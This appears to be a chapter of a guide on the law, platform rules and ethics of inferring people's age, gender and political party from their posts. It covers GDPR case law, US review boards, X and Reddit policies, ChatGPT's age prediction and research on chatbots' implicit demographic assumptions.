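A labeller has to check both the law and the platform's rules, because a study that users accept may be illegal, and a legal one may still break the platform's rules. Suppose a team at a private research institute in Berlin wants to know whether the moderators of a Reddit forum about American news delete more comments by women, older users or Republicans than by other people. The team plans to infer the age, gender and party of 1,000 members from their comments.

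The main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to this team because the institute is in the EU, even if every member of the forum lives in Texas. It can also apply to a team in Texas that profiles people in the EU.

### Whether a pseudonymous account is personal data

The GDPR covers personal data, which means information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The team doesn't know who copper_kettle is, but the user may still be identifiable. A person is identifiable if there is a means of identifying them that someone is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the technology available.

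The EU's highest court applied this test to pseudonymised comments in EDPS v SRB in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the auditing firm Deloitte without telling the writers that it would. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the writers.

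In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it, so the comments collected by the SRB related to their writers. The court also held that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. If Deloitte had no realistic way to find out who wrote a comment, that comment might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB still had to inform the writers, because that duty depended on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments.

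The court was interpreting a regulation for EU institutions that is separate from the GDPR. *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the ruling also guides interpretation of the GDPR because the two laws define personal data and pseudonymisation identically.

Like Deloitte, the Berlin team has comments without names, but its comments are on a public website, where anyone can search for a sentence and find the account that posted it. Using agents like those of Lermen and colleagues to search for the real names of all 1,000 members would cost at most about $4,000. The agents don't identify everyone, but a court could hardly dismiss such a cheap attempt as unlikely. The team should therefore treat its data as personal as long as it holds usernames or searchable text.

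A file with only a random number and three labels for each member is still personal data for the team as long as the team can match the numbers to usernames. It may be anonymous for a colleague elsewhere who has no way to match them.

### Whether a guess counts as sensitive data

The GDPR forbids processing special category data unless an exception applies. These categories include political opinions, racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, and sex life or sexual orientation, but not age or gender.

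Most of the forum's members have never stated a party, so the team would be recording its own guesses. In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing data that indirectly reveals sexual orientation counts as processing special category data. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission would publish parts of the declaration online, including his partner's name. A reader can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. By the same reasoning, "Democrat" is special category data even if the team deduced it from a truck and a concert ticket.

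In Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023), the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is true. If the team labels a Republican a Democrat, it has still processed data about that person's political opinions. A 2024 ruling about an online pharmacy suggests that the prohibition also covers information that is only probably about the person. The court treated customers' orders as health data even though some customers might have been buying medicine for someone else.

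The objection to this broad reading is that almost any fact about a person changes the odds of something sensitive. A first name can suggest religion, and a postcode can suggest ethnicity. If every such connection counted, a shop would need an exception to keep an ordinary mailing list. It is unclear how weak the connection has to be before the rule stops applying. That uncertainty matters little for the party column, which the Berlin team is creating to record political opinions, but it matters more for the comments before anyone has labelled them.

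Gender can become sensitive when combined with other data. If the file records a user as a man and keeps his comment about "my husband", it reveals his sexual orientation, much as the Lithuanian declaration would have. A file that shows a change of gender may reveal information about health. The team can reduce these risks by storing the labels separately from the comments and deleting any label history it doesn't need.

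### When someone has made their politics public

One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The court interprets this exception narrowly, so it may not cover the whole of a project that uses public Reddit posts.

Meta v Bundeskartellamt arose after Germany's competition authority restricted how Facebook's owner combined users' Facebook data with records of their activity on other sites and apps. The court held that people don't make sensitive information public merely by visiting a website that relates to it. Clicking "like" or entering information there makes the data public only if the user had explicitly chosen beforehand to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people. Someone who comments on a public forum has usually made that choice about the comment, but not about everything a reader could infer from it.

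The likely answers for four members of the forum are:

| What the member did | Has the member manifestly made their party public? |
|---|---|
| Wrote "I'm a registered Democrat" | Probably |
| Campaigns openly for Republican candidates in a public forum | Probably, if the posts leave no real doubt |
| Discusses sunscreen, a truck and Taylor Swift | Probably not |
| Stated a party and later deleted the comment | Doubtful |

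A person's public statement about a subject doesn't make their other data on that subject available for use. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and in 2024 the court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about it, collected outside its platform, for personalized advertising. The team can therefore make a good case for recording a member's statement "I'm a registered Democrat", but a weaker one for analysing hundreds of that member's other comments for signs of political belief.

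The exception would also cover few people, since Reddit users rarely declare a party.

### What the research exemption requires

For the remaining members, the team needs either their explicit consent or the GDPR's exception for scientific research. The research exception does not apply automatically to anyone who works at a research institute. The team has to meet several conditions:

- An EU or national law must permit the processing. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for example, allows researchers to use special category data without consent if the research requires it and their interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned.

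- The party labels must be necessary. If a survey of a few hundred members would answer the question, the team will find it hard to show that it needs to infer everyone's party.

- The team must have safeguards. It should collect no more data than it needs, replace usernames with codes where possible, and stop using data that identifies people as soon as the research can do without it.

Under the general rules, the team also needs a legal basis for inferring age, gender and partisanship. For a private institute, that would probably be a legitimate interest that the members' interests don't override. The team would probably have to assess the risks in writing before it starts, because it is profiling people on a sensitive subject.

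The team must also normally tell the members what it is doing. Under the GDPR, researchers don't have to contact people individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. A study of 400,000 users could plausibly rely on this exemption, but the case is weak for a forum of 1,000 because the team could message everyone within a day.

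The GDPR doesn't define scientific research in its binding articles. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted draft guidance, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), and opened it to public consultation. The draft then influenced negotiations over a new legal definition. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working document from the same month, proposes five principles: independence, a contribution to the public interest, the development of scientific knowledge, a systematic and ethical method, and openness that lets others verify the results. The Berlin team could meet all five, but a campaign consultant who labels the same members to decide whom to persuade would meet few.

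### What the Digital Omnibus would change

That working document is part of the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. None of the package's changes to the GDPR is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament should have its own position in February 2027. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that.

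| Subject | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Broad definition based on whether someone is identifiable | A narrower definition | Keep the definition and clarify pseudonymisation |
| Scientific research | No binding definition | A broad definition that includes commercial research | A definition based on principles, with some exemptions from other duties |
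| Sensitive data in AI development | No specific exception | A new exception | The exception with more safeguards |

The change to the definition of personal data would have mattered most to labellers. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under the Commission's proposal, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal. A labeller could then have argued more easily that a file of pseudonymous accounts falls outside the law. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

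The Council rejected it. In its April working document, the Council instead asks the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents other people from identifying someone. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, adds a paragraph about passing pseudonymised data to someone who has the means to identify people. That paragraph would apply to a labeller who shares a coded file with a colleague who can trace the accounts.

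The definition of research is still disputed. The Commission's version includes technological development and research with a commercial aim. Parliament's two lead negotiators on the file have proposed opposing alternatives (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). Aura Salla's follows an international template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's covers only autonomous work in the public interest. A platform's internal study of its users' politics might count as research under Salla's version but probably not under Kaljurand's. Members of Parliament also disagree about whether training and testing AI systems can be research, which would affect a team that builds a classifier rather than just using one.

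Wyber, writing on behalf of universities and libraries, argues that a clear definition of research would spare researchers from waiting for courts to decide case by case. Other critics would delete the definition because they think it would justify weaker obligations. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in late November 2026, argues that the nature and methods of the work should determine whether it counts as research, not its expected contribution to innovation. It also asks lawmakers to include studies that check whether earlier results can be reproduced, which would help anyone re-examining another team's labels.

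The April working document limits the exception for AI to cases where a developer did not intend to process sensitive data but some was included incidentally. That version would not cover a classifier trained to recognize Republicans, because its developer intends to process political opinions.

In *Ranking* (2026), the privacy group noyb, which has analysed more than 1,000 amendments by members of Parliament, accuses the member states of accepting "massive loopholes" for AI companies. Irish minister Helen McEntee, speaking for the Council's presidency, said the changes would maintain high standards (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The Council's version would change little for the Berlin team. Political opinions would still be special category data, and pseudonymous accounts could still be personal data.

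### Human-subjects review in the United States

If a university in Ohio ran the same project on American users, it would probably first ask whether its institutional review board (IRB) had to approve the project. These ethics boards apply the Common Rule, the federal regulations that govern research funded by most federal agencies. Many universities also apply it to research they fund themselves.

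The Common Rule protects "human subjects". A person is a human subject if a researcher intervenes in their life, interacts with them, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information about them. Information is private if it concerns behaviour the person could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if the person provided it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay confidential, as with a medical record. A comment on an open forum usually fits neither description, so many review boards conclude that research on public posts falls outside their remit or qualifies for an exemption.

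The word "generates" gives a cautious board a reason to reconsider. The original comments didn't state copper_kettle's party, so one could argue that the Ohio team is generating private information by inferring it. The counterargument is that the definition depends on how people behaved or provided information, and everything the team used was public. The team would also have to be able to readily identify the user. Federal agencies must re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years, and Lermen and colleagues' results are a good reason to do so.

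Rules that distinguish between observing people and interacting with them can miss harmful research. The Zurich researchers who argued with members of r/changemyview would have needed to consider such rules because they interacted with the people they studied. Someone who compiled a list of the same members' political parties without ever speaking to them might not have to, even though the list could do more lasting harm.

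Even in a full review, a board following the Common Rule should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board could ask how the Ohio team will protect its file, but it might not consider what strangers could do with a classifier the team publishes. A finding that a project needs no review therefore does not mean the project is harmless.

### How California treats inferences

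The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but California's Consumer Privacy Act expressly counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences, attitudes or similar traits. An inferred age, gender or party would fit this description.

Californians can ask a business what personal information it holds about them. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that the business must include inferences it made itself, even those based partly on public information that it would not have to disclose. The business can still keep its method of inference secret. If an advertising company had labelled copper_kettle a Democrat, the user could ask to see that label, but the company would first have to verify that the request came from that user.

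The law applies to for-profit businesses that are large or handle many people's data, so it normally wouldn't cover the Ohio university. It also gives extra protection to certain sensitive information, including union membership, religious and philosophical beliefs, and sexual orientation, but its list doesn't name political opinions or party. An inferred party affiliation therefore has special protection in Berlin that it doesn't clearly have in Los Angeles.

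### What X and Reddit permit

Both platforms are stricter than American law. X forbids developers and researchers who use its official interface to infer a user's political affiliation or beliefs, or to store such inferences, according to its page on restricted uses. The same rule covers health, negative financial status, race or ethnicity, religion or philosophy, sex life or sexual orientation, union membership and crime. X does allow aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, such as usernames or user IDs.

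Age and gender are not on X's list, but the same page separately prohibits "individual profiling or psychographic segmentation". A file that records the age and gender of each of 1,000 named accounts looks a lot like individual profiling, while a chart of the group's age distribution does not.

X's rules are also inconsistent about training models. The page on restricted uses forbids developers to train foundation or frontier models on X's content, except for X's own model, Grok. But in its plain-language guidelines for developers, X forbids them to train machine-learning models in general. The narrower rule would allow a small Naive Bayes classifier, but the broader one would not. X is also more cautious about aggregate analysis in the guidelines, saying only that it "may be allowed" for research. A labeller should get X's answer in writing before relying on the more permissive wording.

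The *Responsible Builder Policy* requires researchers to get approval before they use Reddit's data interface. It prohibits processing data to infer "potentially sensitive characteristics", and gives health, political affiliation and sexual orientation as examples. Because these are only examples, Reddit could also treat gender or age as sensitive in some circumstances. Platforms often revise such policies, so a labeller should check the current text on Reddit's website.

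| Activity | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring one user's party | Prohibits it | Prohibits it |
| Inferring one user's age or gender | Not on the list, but may count as individual profiling | Not among the examples |
| Estimating a group's politics | Permits it if nobody stores personal data | Has no stated exception |
| Linking an account to a real person | Restricts it, usually to people who opted in | Prohibits it |
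| Training a model on posts | Prohibits it, at least for large models | Requires written approval |
| Scraping the site | Prohibits it | Prohibits it without approval |

Reddit's policy also affects which software researchers can use for labelling. They can't share Reddit data without written approval, and sending members' comments to an AI company may count as sharing. Running the model on their own computers avoids this problem, but it doesn't make it acceptable to infer someone's party.

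Reddit's rules require researchers to rerun their analysis on the latest data so that it reflects any removals. This protects users who delete their posts, but it would also make the Berlin team drop all the comments it wants to study, which are those that moderators have removed. The team would need Reddit to agree to distinguish moderators' removals from users' own deletions.

### One project, three attributes

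The Berlin team can now compare its three labels:

| | Age | Gender | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data under the GDPR, while linked to an account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Special category data under the GDPR | No | Not by itself | Yes |
| On California's list of sensitive information | No | No | Not named |
| On X's list of traits that developers may not infer | No | No | Yes |
| Among Reddit's examples of sensitive traits | No | No | Yes |

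For age and gender, the team needs a legal basis, a notice to members and Reddit's approval. It should tell Reddit exactly which attributes it will infer, because approval for "a study of moderation" could lead to a dispute later. It should not ask members who are probably under 18 for anything, and should label them only if the study needs them, since children deserve particular protection under the GDPR. Some laws also push platforms to estimate age.

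The team might satisfy German law and still be unable to infer members' party, because Reddit prohibits it. It could record the parties that members have declared, since copying a declaration is not an inference. That would cover few members, and the GDPR would still treat the labels as political opinions. Alternatively, the team could ask members for their party and their explicit consent. If neither approach reached enough people, it would have to drop party from the study.

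On X, a similar study might be able to use the exception for aggregate analysis. Suppose the software estimates that a user has an 80% chance of being a Republican. It adds 0.8 to a running total of Republicans and, if X has removed one of the user's posts, also adds 0.8 to a total of Republicans with removed posts. It discards each user's estimate after adding it. If the totals come to 250 and 50, the study can estimate that 20% of Republicans (50/250) had a post removed, without ever creating a list of Republicans.

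This calculation still briefly infers something about each user, and it is unclear whether X would treat it as permitted aggregate analysis or as a prohibited inference. Cerina's poll, which inferred how individual X users would vote before adding up the results, raises the same question. The GDPR would apply while the calculation runs, however quickly the software discards the estimates. But discarding them leaves nothing for a hacker or a government to obtain afterwards.

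### Whether contract terms should bind public-interest research

Breaking a platform's rules can have legal consequences even when it doesn't break the law. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the American data company hiQ probably did not violate the main federal anti-hacking law by copying public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. A researcher who ignores X's or Reddit's rules also risks losing access or being sued, even if the posts are public.

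The best reason to follow platform rules is that they protect users whom the law may not. The Ohio team could label every member's party without needing a review board's approval or having a duty under California's law, so Reddit's prohibition may be the members' only protection. Users also can't tell a careful researcher from a careless one. Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through an app built by an academic. If good intentions were enough to justify breaking the rules, anyone could break them by claiming good intentions. Researchers who apply for access have also agreed to the conditions.

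The opposing argument is that the companies that write these rules may also be the subject of the research. X forbids developers to use its interface to count active users or, with some exceptions, to measure spam. A company can prevent embarrassing findings by refusing access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it was protecting privacy in line with a Federal Trade Commission order, but a commission official replied that the order did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research.

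EU lawmakers have partly accepted this argument. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. X's guidelines now mention special provisions for such research. The GDPR still applies to posts obtained this way, so researchers need an exception before labelling anyone's politics.

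The case for challenging a platform's rule depends largely on whom the rule protects. X's ban on counting its active users mainly protects X, so a researcher with a serious public-interest question has a good case for challenging it. The bans on inferring party protect users from people who might retaliate against them, so a researcher has a much weaker case for ignoring these bans, particularly without having asked the users or tried using totals instead. If a study of political bias in moderation can't be done without breaking these bans, an independent body should decide whether to make an exception, because the researcher and the platform both have an interest in the answer.

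## How platforms and chatbots label their own users

Reddit and X restrict what outsiders may infer about their users, but both companies infer things about those users themselves. OpenAI also makes inferences about its users, and its mistakes can restrict what an adult may do or leave a 13-year-old in a service meant for adults.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use it over time and their stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they talk about. The prediction can override the date of birth someone gave at sign-up. It can also change, so an adult may lose access to features they have used for months.

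If OpenAI judges that a user is under 18, it moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study tools that it launched in August 2026. Users who say they are 13 to 17 get the same version (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). This version limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play, and it shows no advertisements.

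The account stays active, and an adult who doesn't mind the restrictions can ignore the mistake. To correct it, the adult has to go through Persona, an identity-verification company:

1. The user opens the age setting and chooses to verify.
2. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. An ID must show the user's full name, date of birth and photo, but the user may cover the ID number.
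3. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the selfie or ID, which it deletes within seven days.
4. OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that user's age.

copper_kettle could easily need this process. A parent who asks for help with a daughter's algebra every afternoon and chats about Taylor Swift may look like a teenager.

### How often the predictions are wrong

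OpenAI gives no error rate in its January announcement or help page. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. These errors mattered because OpenAI planned to let adults generate erotic content, a feature it then postponed. The Decoder put under-age weekly users at about 100 million, so a 12% error rate across all of them would misclassify about 12 million as adults. The real number is probably lower, since many minors give their true age and don't depend on the prediction.

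There appears to be no public figure for how often the system mistakes adults for minors, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that it had labelled some adults as teenagers. Without that figure, the 12% is little help in judging how good the system is, because OpenAI could reduce it to zero by treating everyone as a child.

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors. Its model gives each user a score, and the service restricts everyone above a cut-off.

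| | High cut-off | Low cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Minors restricted, out of 100 | 60 | 88 |
| Minors missed | 40 | 12 |
| Adults restricted, out of 900 | 27 | 135 |
| Adults restricted for each minor caught | 0.45 | 1.5 |

The low cut-off's 12% miss rate for minors matches the reported figure, but the other numbers are invented. Moving from the high cut-off to the low one catches 28 more minors and restricts 108 more adults, nearly four per additional minor. The model also restricts more adults per minor caught if many minors state their age honestly. If half of them do, only 50 are left for the model to identify. At the low cut-off it catches 44 of those and still restricts 135 adults, about three per minor caught.

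Repeated checks wrongly flag more people than a single check does. If a monthly check wrongly flagged 1% of adults each time, and the mistakes were independent, about 11% of adults would be flagged at least once within a year. The true share would be lower, because the same adults would probably be flagged repeatedly, but it would still be above 1%.

An outside test suggests that OpenAI does not have a low cut-off for moving accounts to the teen version of ChatGPT, although the company says that it defaults to that version when it is unsure. Testers for Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and wrote as young adolescents (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually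 said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

A system that misses 12% of minors would miss all three of three independent accounts only about once in 580 attempts. The reported rate therefore probably doesn't apply to accounts like these. But a week may be too short for a system that relies partly on an account's history, and adults posing as teenagers may not use ChatGPT the way real teenagers do. The test also can't measure how many adults OpenAI restricts by mistake.

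The clearest failure in this test was that OpenAI's age system did not act on the age the testers had declared, even though ChatGPT had used it in its answers. This failure had little to do with inference. A user who writes "I'm 13" may be an adult drafting a story, so switching the account automatically would cause some errors, but a service could at least ask the user to confirm their age.

### Child safety and the cost of an appeal

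A service that relies on a date of birth protects only the children who give a real one. The consequences can be serious. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled users' delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. Fowler, who works at the institute that ran the test, argues that OpenAI should identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving people access.

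Prediction is also less intrusive than checking everyone's ID. In the example above, only 27 or 135 of the 900 adults would have a reason to prove their age. Someone who values privacy might therefore prefer an imperfect prediction to a universal check.

How much a correct label helps a teenager depends on how good the teen version is. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky support separate versions for minors in principle, but the later tests had mixed results. ChatGPT consistently refused sexual role play. Among 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, the share of answers encouraging the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% before the launch to 94% after it, but the share naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. These figures compare teen accounts before and after the launch, and the underlying model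 may have changed in between. They don't measure what a teenager loses by staying in the adult version, which one would need to know to decide how many mistaken restrictions to accept.

The main privacy objection is that appealing can require a pseudonymous user to give up their anonymity. The company may have known only a username and an email address, but to correct its mistake the user has to show a face or a legal name to another company. A government ID reveals far more than whether the user is at least 18, which is the only fact in dispute. The trade publication Biometric Update also criticized OpenAI for calling the process "fast" and "simple" without plainly labelling it as biometrics or facial recognition.

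Deleting the images after seven days reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled age appeals. Those users had given up their anonymity to correct or contest an age decision. Giving up anonymity is especially harmful to someone hiding from an abusive partner, or a transgender person whose ID shows a former name. Some people have no suitable ID at all.

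Services can reduce how often adults have to prove their age and how much they reveal when they do. They could ask for proof only when a user requests something restricted, so an adult who wants recipes wouldn't have to upload anything. They could also accept a credential that proves only that the holder is over 18. The European Commission has developed an app for this purpose. Whoever issues the credential still has to check the person's age, but the service doesn't need to learn who they are.

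### Other platforms and the laws behind age checks

YouTube introduced age prediction in the United States in 2025, before OpenAI did. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) compares the two systems. YouTube estimates age from what people search for and watch, and from how old their account is. It turns off personalized advertising for users it judges to be under 18. Adults misjudged as minors can appeal with an ID, a selfie or a credit card. A credit card identifies its owner, but a user who has already paid YouTube reveals little more by using one.

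Since July 2025, Reddit has required users in the United Kingdom to prove their age before they can see certain adult content. This produces fewer hidden mistakes than predicting users' ages, but every adult who wants to see the content has to provide proof.

The laws behind these systems create different incentives. Some impose duties only once a company knows that a user is a child:

- The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a general-purpose website to get parental consent if it actually knows it is collecting data from a child under 13.
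- California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take breaks, at least every three hours.
- The EU's Digital Services Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, but it doesn't oblige the platform to collect more data to find out.

A company can avoid some of these duties by not learning its users' ages, but newer laws make that harder. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography and certain other harmful material to use "highly effective" age checks, and asking users to state their age isn't enough. Since December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. It also bars platforms from accepting only government ID as proof of age, which partly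 addresses the objection about anonymity.

Platforms also face pressure from courts. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. But OpenAI has a financial reason to choose a high cut-off for labelling someone a minor. It shows no advertisements to users it judges to be minors, so it loses potential revenue on each account it restricts, whether or not the label is correct. There is no evidence that it has chosen a high cut-off for this reason.

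### Age and gender for advertisers

Platforms also infer attributes to choose advertisements, and they can profit from labels that are fairly inaccurate. Suppose half of a site's users are women, and its gender labels are right for 70% of women and 70% of men. If a company advertises women's running shoes only to users labelled "woman", its audience will be 70% women, compared with 50% if it advertised to all users. The same number of advertisements would therefore reach 40% more women.

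A man wrongly shown an advertisement for women's shoes loses very little. Labels with the same error rate do more harm if an employer uses them to advertise a well-paid job only to men. The 70% of women who are labelled correctly would never see the advertisement, and correcting the remaining labels would exclude the other 30% too. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether an advertising label is acceptable.

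Reddit states in its July 2026 privacy policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Inferred attributes derived from user data* (2026), that it infers users' age range, gender and preferred languages. X's May 2026 policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Sensitive Attribute Inference* (2026), covers inferences about age range, languages and interests, including politics. An interest in politics does not show which party a user supports, but X also reserves the right to use sensitive personal information to make inferences where the law permits. The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting advertisements through profiling based on special category data, such as political opinions.

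X and Reddit therefore give themselves more freedom than their developer rules give outsiders, and there is a reasonable case for the difference. A platform already holds the data and can use a label without sharing it, while each list an outsider makes is another file that could leak. Users also know they can ask the platform for a copy of their data.

But this argument is a better reason to limit the sharing of labels than to create labels. The platform profits from its inferences, and outsiders can't easily check how accurate they are or which users they get wrong. An academic who estimates the share of women in a forum and then discards the individual estimates may intrude less than a platform that keeps a gender label on every account. Advertising was also among the uses that made participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study least comfortable.

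### What chatbots assume without saying so

A chatbot can also respond to a user's apparent age or gender even if nobody built a system to predict them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) examined this in three small open models, using 14,000 simulated conversations. In each conversation, an invented user introduced themselves and then asked for six pieces of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Only some users stated their age, gender, race or social status.

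The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers. They trained it on introductions that either stated a group or gave no information, then applied it later in the conversations. When users gave no race but mentioned things stereotypically associated with Asian people, the probe classified 98.8% of them as Asian based on the internal numbers of Google's Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral.

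Some assumptions persisted even when users had said otherwise. If a man said he was a man and then discussed stereotypically female hobbies, the model's internal state could shift towards "female". For Meta's Llama 3.1, the probe detected the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of such conversations.

Asking the chatbot "What is my gender?" would seldom reveal this assumption. When users had not stated their group, the models named the group suggested by stereotypes in at most 2% of their answers to direct questions. The assumption could still appear in other answers. For example, after a conversation full of stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote a story about a festival from the user's culture and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop.

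These conversations were unusually stereotyped, since every request in a conversation pointed to the same group. The effect seems to be much weaker in real conversations, which are more mixed. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 real conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their own demographics. They added a question about salary, benefits, medicine, law or politics to each conversation and compared the answers of three models.

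Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by about $360 on average and never by more than $571. But recommendations from two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. On yes-or-no questions, the models gave the two groups furthest apart different answers to at most about 2.5 of 50 questions. The topic of the earlier conversation, such as travel or a job search, predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did.

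The researchers also asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer the users' demographics from one conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common group for gender and English proficiency, but not for age, education, marital status, ethnicity or religion. A single ordinary conversation therefore gives a chatbot little information about its user's demographics, but longer histories give it more. When Zaman and Garimella gave Llama 3.3 increasing amounts of people's ChatGPT histories, it typically settled on the correct gender after the first 5% of messages, the smallest amount they tried, but needed 70% for age.

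Many chatbots now carry information from one conversation to the next. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) tested whether this changes ChatGPT's answers. The researchers gave ChatGPT a Republican or Democratic user's views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, either through its memory or custom instructions, and then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers to the Republican user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often.

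With so few questions, some of these differences could be due to chance. Stating the four views also comes close to declaring a party, so the result is better evidence that ChatGPT uses political information across chats than that it can detect a party from subtle clues. Users can also find it hard to know what a chatbot will remember. Repeating the statements up to ten times put nothing in ChatGPT's memory, but after a discussion of abortion, ChatGPT stored a detailed summary of the user's views.

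### Showing, correcting or switching off the inference

Showing people what a system has inferred about them lets them notice mistakes. ChatGPT's settings show whether OpenAI treats the user as under 18, but not which signals led to that judgement. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype built on Meta's Llama 2 that showed more. Beside each conversation, it displayed the model's apparent assumptions about the user's age, gender, education and social status, with a confidence level for each. The 19 people who tried it generally appreciated seeing these assumptions, though most were students or researchers.

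Users could also change an assumption and have the chatbot answer again, which revealed differences that a single answer would hide. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

A dashboard can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on conversations generated by language models, which may contain the same stereotypes the dashboard is meant to expose. They also dropped the "non-binary" category because the generated conversations mixed it up with sexual orientation. Users could still mark themselves as neither male nor female.

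Correction works well technically if users are willing to say who they are. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues adjusted the models' internal numbers towards the group each user had stated. The models then treated that group as the most likely one in more than 77% of conversations, despite the stereotyped topics. But when users had stated nothing and the models were adjusted towards "no information", answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

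Users who want to remain unlabelled are in a difficult position. A woman whom a chatbot treats as a man can correct it by disclosing her gender, and an adult can stop OpenAI's age predictions by verifying their age with Persona. These options are less helpful to someone who doesn't want the company to have the information at all. An advertising platform may even benefit when a user corrects a wrong gender label, because it then has the user's stated gender instead of a guess.

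ChatGPT users can switch off memory to keep the chatbot from carrying assumptions from one conversation to the next. The model can still respond to clues in the current conversation, and switching off memory doesn't opt users out of age prediction. Removing demographic assumptions also wouldn't fix advice that depends on whether someone last talked about travel or jobs.

For many requests, the chatbot could avoid guessing a user's gender by asking for the details it needs. If copper_kettle wants help choosing a jacket, the chatbot can ask about size and style, and it has no reason to remember the answers as a fact about the user's gender.

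## Preparing a labelled dataset for release

Many journals and funders ask researchers to share their data so that others can check and reuse it. If the data includes people's age, gender or party, the researcher can't control how others use those labels once they are shared.

Removing usernames does little to protect people's anonymity if the file still contains their posts, because a search for a distinctive sentence can lead back to the account that posted it. An exact timestamp can also identify the account, since few people comment in a small forum in the same minute.

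### How a few columns single people out

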